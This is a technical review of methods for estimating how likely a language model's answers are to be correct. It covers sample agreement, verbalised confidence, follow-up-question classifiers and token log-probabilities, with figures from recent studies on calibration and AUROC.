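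*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested three mid-sized open models on 17 tasks. The AUROC of agreement rose from 0.71 with two samples to 0.79 with eight in mathematics, and from 0.63 to 0.71 in the humanities. The confidence that the models stated in a single response scored 0.71 in mathematics and 0.69 in the humanities, so agreement across eight samples improved on this by only about 0.03 in the humanities. For one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, agreement was a weaker signal with long reasoning than with short reasoning when the total number of tokens was the same, possibly because long reasoning already rules out alternatives that would otherwise have appeared as different answers.

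### Errors that repeat every time

More samples give a better estimate of how often a model will give an answer, which is different from how likely the answer is to be right. For example, if a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, about 95 of 100 samples will be "Sydney", even though the correct answer is Canberra.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy detected varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.46. The low figure for repeated errors largely follows from their definition, because a repeated error has an entropy of about zero while some right answers vary. More importantly, as Qwen and Llama models increased in size, varying errors became much rarer,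 but repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Agreement may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often a model's majority answer is wrong despite high agreement on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Members of a university course sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which came out in 2025 and do not reason before answering unless prompted to. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version, but Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with a fixed version and again found high agreement and 48% accuracy.

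A smaller check covered Claude models that reason internally, with ten samples for each of 48 questions and no control over temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached the same level of agreement. These rates are rough because there were so few questions, but they suggest that a threshold set on one model may not work on another, even one from the same company.

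In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined why a model's repeated answers agree when they are wrong. They simulated independent draws from a model that prefers certain wrong answers on each question. On GPQA Diamond, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement among GPT-4.1's answers when the majority was wrong, and nearly all of it in five open-weight models. If such preferences explain the agreement, extra samples will keep confirming the same mistake.

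Some of this agreement comes from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options twice for each of the 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's majority choice had the same content across the orders in only 56% of cases. When measuring agreement on multiple-choice questions, it is therefore better to shuffle the options between samples and count answers by content instead of by letter.

### Cost and interface limits

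Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and comparing them takes more. SelfCheckGPT's biographies averaged eight sentences, so checking each one against twenty others took about 160 further prompts. Semantic entropy needs 18 entailment checks for ten answers that all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. With white-box access, a probe can estimate semantic entropy in one pass, which avoids a five- to tenfold increase in generation compute, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). Reasoning models use most of their compute on the reasoning itself. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* allowed up to 60,000 tokens per response, so eight samples of one question could use 480,000.

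In a simulation on his stored answers, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus had formed. This took 19.8 samples on average instead of 50 and did not change the error rate of the majority answer. The exact interval above does not apply when sampling stops this way, because it assumes that the user fixed the number of samples in advance.

If the provider fixes the temperature, as with GPT-6 Astra, the user can still repeat the question and count how often each answer appears. These counts estimate the answer frequencies at the provider's setting, which are what matter for predicting the answers customers get. But if the answers all agree, the user can't raise the temperature to get more variety. Comparing two models' levels of agreement is also risky if their fixed temperatures differ.

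If an interface returns only one answer per request, the user sends the full prompt again for every sample, including sampled answers to follow-up questions. The requests can run in parallel, so twenty samples need not take twenty times as long as one. The user should start each request in a fresh conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them. They should also turn off any response cache in their software, because it could return twenty copies of one answer.

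## Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model to write down how likely its answer is to be right takes less compute than repeating the question ten or twenty times. This number, called verbalised confidence, adds one line to the response and requires only text access. Another method asks the model dozens of yes-or-no questions after it answers and trains a small classifier on the replies. This method needs graded answers and, in its standard form, log-probabilities.

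### Wording the request

The prompt should explain the confidence scale. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Its prompt explained that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) described eight bands in words, from 95–100 for an obvious answer to below 25 for one that the model should consider reversing. For open-ended questions, the prompt also has to define what counts as correct, such as whether a year is enough or the full date is needed.

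Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use few of the available values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. The most common value was 95 for GPT-5.2 and 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better. Dai and Wang measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well the confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model does the task itself. With this scale, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unusual ranges caused problems. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of one model's replies were clearly out of range.

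Small changes in the wording of the request also change the confidence a model reports. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash fixed and reworded the request for confidence. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4 to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. Anyone who edits the prompt therefore has to set the threshold again.

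### When to ask

The output format should put the answer before the confidence number, because a number written first cannot depend on the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides a further reason for this order, from experiments on the open model Gemma 3 27B. Changing the model's activations at the first token after the answer raised or lowered its stated confidence, while changing them just before the answer had no effect. Copying activations from a high-confidence question to a low-confidence one also raised the confidence stated for the second question.

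This suggests that the model computes its confidence as it completes the answer and retrieves it when asked to state it. The activations after the answer also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token log-probabilities did not explain, so a stated number can contain information that log-probabilities lack. However, the main experiments suppressed written reasoning, and only the providers can repeat them on closed models.

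The user can ask for the number in the same response as the answer or in a second request. Meyer and colleagues tried both on 99 trivia questions. For DeepSeek Flash, the AUROC was 0.956 in the same response and 0.920 in a second request. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 0.937 and 0.959. These differences are too small to favour either method, because each model made only eight or nine errors, and moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by more than 0.1.

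Stated confidence depends more on whether the answer appears to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a question with each of its four options in turn, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On MMLU, six open models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the option appeared as their own reply, and their calibration error was 0.18 higher. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 points and 0.087.

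The remedy is to start a new conversation, paste in the question and the answer, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC, so we don't know how much this helps rank correct answers above wrong ones. If pasting lowers every score by the same amount, a user with graded answers could get the same benefit by recalibrating. The experiment also presented options the models would not have chosen as the models' own answers, so the effect on their real answers may differ.

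### Reading the reply and recalibrating it

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for the answer and the number in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The program should reject anything outside the scale. A reply of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 could mean 90% or 0.9%, so guessing is risky.

In *ConfidenceBench*, 19% of GPT-5 Nano's replies contained no usable answer. Across all the models, most such replies were to questions about the exact words of a book, which some models declined to answer on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would favour models that refuse hard questions. In a product, it makes more sense to send these cases to a person.

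Recalibration replaces each confidence value the model states with the share of graded answers with that value that were right. When GPT-5.2 stated 95 in Dai and Wang's tests, it was right 85% of the time, so 95 becomes 0.85. The model stated 95 in 42% of its replies, so grading about 240 answers would yield about 100 with that value. The standard error of the 0.85 estimate would be √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 3.6 percentage points.

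Rare values need some smoothing. If r of n answers at a value are right and the model's overall accuracy is a, the user can estimate

p = (r + m·a) / (n + m)

where m is a small number such as 10. Suppose a model states 60 only four times and is right each time, with an overall accuracy of 0.81. The raw share is 1, but the smoothed estimate is (4 + 8.1)/14, or 0.86. With only a few dozen graded answers, it is safer to fit a curve with two parameters, such as a logistic function of the stated confidence, than to estimate every value separately.

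Neither method can separate answers with the same stated value. By Dai and Wang's averages, GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 95 for roughly a third of its errors, which would all stay tied with the right answers at 95. The problem looks worse for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stated 100 in 68% of its replies and was right in 79% of those, hardly above its overall accuracy of 78%. In a single set of answers, these figures would limit the AUROC to about 0.57, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. Averaging over three datasets may explain part of the gap, but the reported AUROC is still doubtful.

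A second signal can break ties in stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues averaged the stated confidence with the agreement among three further answers. The AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet 5, but neither change was statistically reliable.

Before recalibrating, the user should check by hand the confident answers that the grader marked wrong, because a right answer with a wrong label looks like overconfidence. In the trivia test, exact matching marked as wrong four right answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5. Correcting these labels and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek Flash's accuracy from 86% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 88% to 92%.

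Long answers need a confidence score for each claim. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Its mean confidence was 0.92 for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for those it contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, but one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90, so a reader could not have relied on the score to catch that error.

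### From early overconfidence to newer models

Stated confidence had a poor reputation at first. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models were often overconfident, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated. Others criticised stated confidence for clustering on round numbers, and the usual advice was to use log-probabilities instead where available.

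The early evidence was more mixed than that advice suggests. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained further on human feedback. On three question sets, the models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the calibration error.

*ConfidenceBench* compares several generations on the same questions. The table adds a reference score of a(1 − a) to its results, which is the Brier score a model would get if it gave its overall accuracy a as its confidence for every answer. A lower score means the confidence values for individual answers are useful.

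| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Reference a(1 − a) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
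| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The stated confidences of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were no better than this constant. Their successors did clearly better. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this, since Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 but had a much lower Brier score. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is also recent, but its stated confidence had little to do with whether it was right. It usually stated either about 25 or at least 80.

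The levels in the table would not hold for ordinary questions, because a quarter of the questions in the set were about things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The set also predates the GPT-6 models.

### Hsiao's warning and two-sided argument

Hsiao tested whether a better prompt could improve stated confidence, using up to 18 models. The models judged other texts rather than their own answers. In the main test, ten models read a source document and a claim, decided whether the source supported the claim, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The test used 2,700 claims from nine datasets.

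The improved prompt added a warning, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations," and an instruction to look for possible mistakes before giving a high score. It also had the model argue that the claim was supported, then that it was not, and then decide. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8% in the paper's calibration plot and from 9.1% to 3.3% in its main results table. The error fell for all ten models, though only from 13.1% to 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

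Most of the improvement came from the warning. On the five newer models, the warning alone lowered the calibration error by an average of 3.6 percentage points, while the two-sided argument alone had no clear effect. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding the argument to the warning raised the error by about 2 points. The argument spread the scores over more of the scale on most models, which may help break ties, but it also makes every response longer. A user who only wants better calibration can start with the warning.

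Hsiao also found that, with both additions, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) fell by 1.8 points on older models such as GPT-4o and rose by 0.7 on newer ones such as GPT-5.4. Calibration error fell in both groups, from an average of about 11% with the plain prompt to 6.7% for the older models and 7.9% for the newer ones with both additions. The steady improvement in *ConfidenceBench* therefore does not appear when models judge claims against a source.

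The comparison with log-probabilities was much narrower. It covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on SummEval, a set of summaries with expert ratings. The log-probability method, G-Eval, asks for a rating on a short scale and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. Hsiao measured how well G-Eval and stated confidence each matched the expert ratings, and how much the match weakened on more subjective criteria. G-Eval's match weakened less on the two older models, while stated confidence's weakened less on the two newer ones. Stated confidence's overall match with the experts also improved steadily across the four models, while G-Eval's fluctuated.

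This is evidence that stated scores have improved on GPT models, but it does not show that they predict errors better than log-probabilities do. The test measured agreement with human opinions of summaries, not how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). The two methods also used different prompts and asked for different kinds of judgement.

Hsiao excludes tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, which most work on correctness prediction uses. The findings probably carry over best to answers based on a document, because the model can check the document again before it states its confidence. A model that answers from memory has nothing to check against, and the arguments on both sides may rely on the same mistake.

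The size of the improvement is also likely to differ. Models state higher confidence in answers that appear as their own, so a warning tested on other texts may not lower their confidence enough. Pasting the answer into a new conversation would make the task more like Hsiao's. The warning could lower other models' confidence too much. Claude Opus 4.6 was already underconfident on all four kinds of question in *ConfidenceBench*, so telling it that it is overconfident would probably make its calibration worse.

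The warning is still easy to test by comparing results with and without it on a few hundred graded answers. The comparison should include AUROC as well as calibration error, since recalibration can correct general overconfidence without any warning.

### Fifty follow-up questions

Sam and colleagues ask many questions about an answer instead of one. The model first answers question x with a, at temperature 0. The user then sends x and a again with each follow-up question qⱼ and records how probable "yes" is compared with "no":

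zⱼ = P(yes | x, a, qⱼ)

These values are the inputs to a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier trained on graded answers:

P(right) = σ(β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The researchers wrote a few of the roughly 50 questions by hand, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and had GPT-4 generate another 40. They also added the model's confidence before and after it saw its answer and, for questions with fixed options, the probability of each option.

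Many of the generated questions, such as "Are you capable of generating poetry?", have nothing to do with the answer. The probability of "yes" can still shift slightly with the preceding text, and the classifier can use any shift that tends to accompany errors. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences also gave useful features, though usually weaker ones. The method can therefore work even if the model has no insight into its own mistakes.

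Training gave right and wrong answers equal total weight, so the classifier's output is set for a case where half of all answers are right. If the real share of right answers is π, the user can correct the output by adding ln(π/(1 − π)) to the sum inside σ. If 80% of answers are right, the correction is ln 4, or 1.39, and an output of 0.5 becomes 0.8.

The table gives the AUROCs for the two closed models in the study. The "top-5 log-probabilities" column is for a classifier trained on the five values the interface returned, and the "one question" column is for P(True).

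| Dataset and model | Top-5 log-probabilities | One question | Semantic entropy | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths), GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| CodeContests (programming), GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Natural Questions (facts), GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
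| Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD (reading), GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the method helped most in mathematics and programming. On factual questions it did no better than semantic entropy, which needs no graded answers. It scored much higher with Llama 3 models, reaching 0.95 or above on Natural Questions, where classifiers trained on activations reached 0.65 to 0.71.

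Some competing methods look unusually weak. Agreement among ten answers scored only 0.50 on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, although Wang and colleagues found that agreement was correlated with accuracy on the same problems with an older model. If the comparison did not match final answers properly, the advantage of the follow-up questions is smaller than it appears.

The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, also date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them reasons internally before answering. A newer model might answer "yes" to nearly every question about its confidence, which would give the classifier little information.

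A trained classifier carries over to new data to some extent. For Llama 3 70B, a classifier trained on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.90 on Natural Questions, and one trained on Natural Questions had an AUROC of 0.79 on SQuAD. A user with few graded answers of their own could therefore start by training on a public dataset.

### Sampling when the probabilities are missing

Every result in the last column of the table depends on log-probability access, although Sam and colleagues call their method "black-box". Users of GPT-6 Astra or Claude cannot run this version of the method.

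For text-only users, the paper replaces the probability of a "yes" with the share of "yes" replies when each follow-up question is asked k times at a temperature above zero. This share is only an estimate, and how much its error matters depends on how widely the true probabilities vary.

Suppose a feature averages 0.9 across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its true variance is 0.01, and estimating it from k = 20 replies adds about 0.004 of sampling variance, so most of the variation is signal. If the feature instead averages 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.02, its true variance is 0.0004 and sampling adds about 0.001. Most of the variation is then noise, and the classifier will learn to give the feature little weight.

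Sam and colleagues also prove a convergence result. With n graded answers and k samples per follow-up question, the estimated weights approach the best weights at the rate

O(1/√n + √n/k)

The first term is the usual error from having a limited number of graded answers. The second comes from sampling, and it shrinks only if k grows faster than √n. With n = 1,000 and k = 20, the first term is 0.03 and the second is 1.6. These are not actual errors because the constants are unknown, but the result gives no assurance at that sample size. The two terms are equal when k = n, which here means 1,000 samples per question.

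In practice the loss may be smaller. In one experiment, replacing the probabilities with samples lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. However, the researchers drew those samples from GPT-3.5's log-probabilities, not from a text-only interface. They also tested the method on HaluEval, a dataset for detecting made-up answers, where it scored only 0.59 with exact probabilities. The method had little predictive signal to begin with, so the experiment does not show how sampling would affect a score such as 0.79.

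Checking one answer with 50 questions and 20 samples per question takes 1,000 requests. Training on 1,000 graded answers, as the study did for its GPT models, would therefore take a million requests before the first prediction. If the question and answer together take 500 tokens, each check uses 500,000 input tokens. A reasoning model may also write hundreds of tokens before each "yes" or "no".

An interface that returns 20 replies per request would reduce the 1,000 requests to 50. Asking fewer questions also reduces the number of requests. On SQuAD with Llama 3 8B, five to ten questions gave an AUROC of about 0.90 and all 50 gave 0.95, although this test used exact probabilities rather than samples. At one reply per request, ten questions with 20 samples each would still take 200 requests, while stated confidence takes none beyond the one for the answer. A text-only user should therefore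 test stated confidence first, and try sampled follow-up questions only if its AUROC is too low and the errors are serious enough to justify hundreds of requests per answer.

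## Computing confidence from token log-probabilities

If an interface returns log-probabilities, users can compute a confidence score from the same request that produced the answer, while asking sampled follow-up questions can take hundreds of extra requests. The score is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because both the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and the reasoning the model writes before answering can push the probabilities towards 1, even when the answer is wrong.

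### Scoring a whole answer

Let pᵢ be the probability of an answer's i-th token, given the question and the tokens before it, and let ℓᵢ be its logarithm. The probability of an answer with n tokens is the product:

P(a | q) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ = exp(Σᵢ ℓᵢ)

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their log-probabilities are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051. These sum to −0.380, and exp(−0.380) is 0.68. At temperature 1, the model would write exactly this answer about 68 times in 100.

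The product shrinks as answers get longer. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of only 0.21, so a long right answer can score below a short wrong one. The length-normalised probability corrects for this by averaging the log-probabilities before taking the exponential:

exp((1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ) = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is 0.88 for the three-token answer and 0.95 for the thirty-token one.

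Averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. In a sentence of 20 tokens, 19 might each have a probability of 0.99 and the year of an event only 0.3. The geometric mean is 0.93, which suggests high confidence, although the model would usually have written a different year. The lowest token probability, 0.3, is a better warning here.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) warns that raw log-probabilities vary in scale between responses, which makes direct comparison unreliable. It instead scores each response by the share of its tokens whose log-probability is above that response's average. This score ignores the overall level, so a response with low probabilities throughout can score as well as one with high probabilities.

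### Comparing the alternatives at one position

If the interface also returns alternatives to the chosen token, the user can measure how close the competition was. Entropy measures the spread over all the alternatives, and the margin is the gap between the top two:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ  margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

In the earlier example, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" had probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The entropy is 0.52 nats, and the margin between the top two probabilities is 0.73. Some researchers instead use the difference between the top two log-probabilities, which is about 2 here. This difference still distinguishes between answers whose top probabilities all round to 1.

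For a multiple-choice question, the user reads the log-probability of each option letter at the position where the answer belongs, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

P(option k) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) used log-probability margins to measure the confidence of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, on 7,743 exam questions. When Qwen answered only the 20% of English questions with the largest margins, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%.

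Before rescaling, the user should check how much probability the option letters held. Qwen gave them only 26% of the probability with one prompt ending and all of it with another. Jais often answered Arabic questions with an Arabic letter, so the Latin letters alone held 48% of the probability, compared with 93% for both alphabets together. Counting both alphabets changed the predicted option on 35% of the questions. It barely changed the AUROC, but Jais was only about seven percentage points better than guessing on those questions, so there was little to gain.

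The same calculation works for ratings. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) read the probability of every point on scales from 1 to 5 and 1 to 9, and found that entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items.

### The probability of "True"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models judge their own answers. The prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score comes from the probabilities of the two letters:

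P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

This method takes one more request, with a reply of one or two tokens. Unlike the product of token probabilities, it does not directly penalise an answer for having many possible wordings.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school maths and code. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. But without examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 graded examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for code and school maths than for short answers.

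Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are overconfident in their own responses, which may also raise P(True). In the comparison by Sam and colleagues, P(True) did about as well as guessing for two GPT models on school maths.

A model can spell the same verdict in several ways, such as "True" and "true". *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "true" and all that mean "false", and uses the difference between the two sums as the score. However, it sets the score to 1 whenever the two most probable tokens express the same verdict. If "True" has a probability of 0.36, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.31, the score is 1, indicating complete certainty, although the difference is only 0.38.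 Using the difference in every case avoids this.

### Why a likely token can be wrong

A token probability is the chance that the model continues the text with that token, so a misconception that is common in the training data can have a high probability.

Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete despite meaning the same thing. Asked for France's capital, a model might answer "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.3 and a full sentence naming Paris with probability 0.2. The city then has a total probability of 1, but no single wording has more than 0.5. Short, fixed answers reduce the problem, and probability-weighted semantic entropy adds together the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing.

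*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for whether counting other wordings of the options could change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. It could not if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if the top option has 0.60, the next has 0.25 and 0.15 falls outside the listed options, the top option stays first because 0.15 is less than the gap of 0.35. The confidence is still uncertain, because other wordings of the top option could raise its probability from 0.60 to as much as 0.75.

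Most tokens in a sentence don't state a fact. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the first five words mostly repeat the question and will have probabilities close to 1. Only "Sydney" can make the sentence false, so a confidence score should focus on the tokens that state the answer.

Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that paraphrasing a question can substantially change the confidence score computed from a model's option probabilities. Averaging over several paraphrases makes the score more stable, but each paraphrase takes another request.

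### What a short list of alternatives leaves out

Interfaces return only the most likely tokens, often between five and twenty. Suppose the five returned probabilities are 0.50, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05. They add up to 0.80 and have an entropy of 1.10 nats, or 1.16 after rescaling to add up to 1. The missing 0.20 could belong to four tokens with 0.05 each, which would make the true entropy 1.70, or to a thousand equally likely tokens, which would make it 2.81. The returned probabilities are the same in both cases, so recording the missing probability as a separate feature is safer than removing it by rescaling.

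The list may also omit an option the user needs. If it contains "A" but not "C", the probability of "C" is no higher than the lowest probability on the list, and no higher than the total probability left over for unlisted tokens. If "A" has 0.98, "C" has at most 0.02, which is precise enough for most purposes. But "A", "a", " A" and other spellings can fill the list and leave out another likely option. If an interface returns only the chosen token's log-probability, the user can still compute the product and the geometric mean, but not the margin or entropy.

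Some scores are designed to use only the most likely tokens at each position. *TERMINATOR* (2026) averages the negative log-probabilities of the top 20. The average is high when one token dominates, because the other 19 then have very low probabilities.

### How post-training changes calibration

In early work on multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy well when the prompt listed lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt, but worsened when "none of the above" replaced an option. These were mostly pretrained models, which had learned only to predict the next token.

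OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave as an assistant. On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match much worse. The probabilities could still be informative. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

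Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining calibrates a model because it penalises the model for giving the actual text a low log-probability. If the model gives its leading answers 70% on questions where they are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the penalty, so training should remove the error. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, and a model can earn the full reward without keeping its probabilities calibrated.

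Their results from more than 650 experiments fit this account. Nearly all pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, whatever their size, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the pretrained model and one trained on example answers were better calibrated than one trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The study measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the same meaning, so post-training can also distort the agreement scores that text-only users compute.

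The type of post-training affects how reliable a model's confidence is. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further on the same tasks in three ways. Training on example answers gave an average AUROC of 0.879 and a calibration error of 0.034, while reinforcement learning left the calibration error at 0.135. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so further training on example answers can reverse the harm to calibration. Customers of a closed model usually cannot do this training themselves.

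### Near certainty after reasoning

Reasoning causes a separate problem, because the model has usually stated its conclusion before it writes its final answer. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. In 95 to 99.9% of the responses, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right.

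Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to another answer. The model switched to that answer in 92 to 100% of cases, and the new decision token was again almost certain. They conclude that at this token the model extracts the result of the reasoning and does not evaluate it. In the earlier formula for reasoning models, p(a | q, r) is close to 1 for nearly every chain of reasoning r, even if different chains lead to different answers. The uncertainty is in which chain the model writes, so the probability of a single final token cannot show it.

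Reinforcement learning did little to correct this. For Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% but lowered the calibration error only from 0.168 to 0.148. Training on the correct options lowered the error to 0.060, with an accuracy of 81.3%. However, the models trained on correct options answered directly, while the others reasoned first, so the type of training may not explain the whole difference. On competition maths, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that calibration errors were above 0.3 in every model it evaluated and that overconfidence grew during reinforcement learning.

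The tokens before the final answer may be more useful. *TERMINATOR* found that its confidence score spikes where the answer first appears in the reasoning. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) splits a response into windows, such as the first or last k tokens, to track how the log-probabilities change. Both approaches need log-probabilities for the reasoning, so neither works on closed models whose reasoning is hidden.

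### The score-granularity study

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, asked how finely a user can set a threshold on a confidence score. They tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 25 usable combinations of model and question set. Stated confidence took a median of six distinct values per combination, and a median of 58% of cases shared the most common value. Often, no threshold would have let a user accept just the most confident 70% of answers. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking of answers worse in all six combinations tested.

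The researchers could get log-probabilities for only two of the nine models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini, because of the interfaces they used. Log-probabilities are available elsewhere for at least two of the other seven. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and read its probabilities, and Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, obtained log-probabilities for GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI's own interface.

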